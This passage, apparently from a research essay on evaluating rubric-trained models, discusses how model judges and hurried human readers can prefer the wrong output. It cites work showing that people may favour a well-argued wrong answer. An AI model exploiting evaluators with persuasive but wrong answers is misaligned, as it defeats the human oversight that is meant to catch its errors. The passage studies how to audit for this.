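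The evidence for these audits is mostly indirect. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without the rubric often preferred the untrained model even though the trained model scored higher, but those judges were models rather than people. Human audits would also catch few errors of the kind Wen and colleagues studied, because hurried readers can prefer a well-argued wrong answer. For factual work, readers would need help from critics. For research plans, they would have to be experts who record their verdicts before reading any critique, and someone would have to carry out a few of the plans they disliked.
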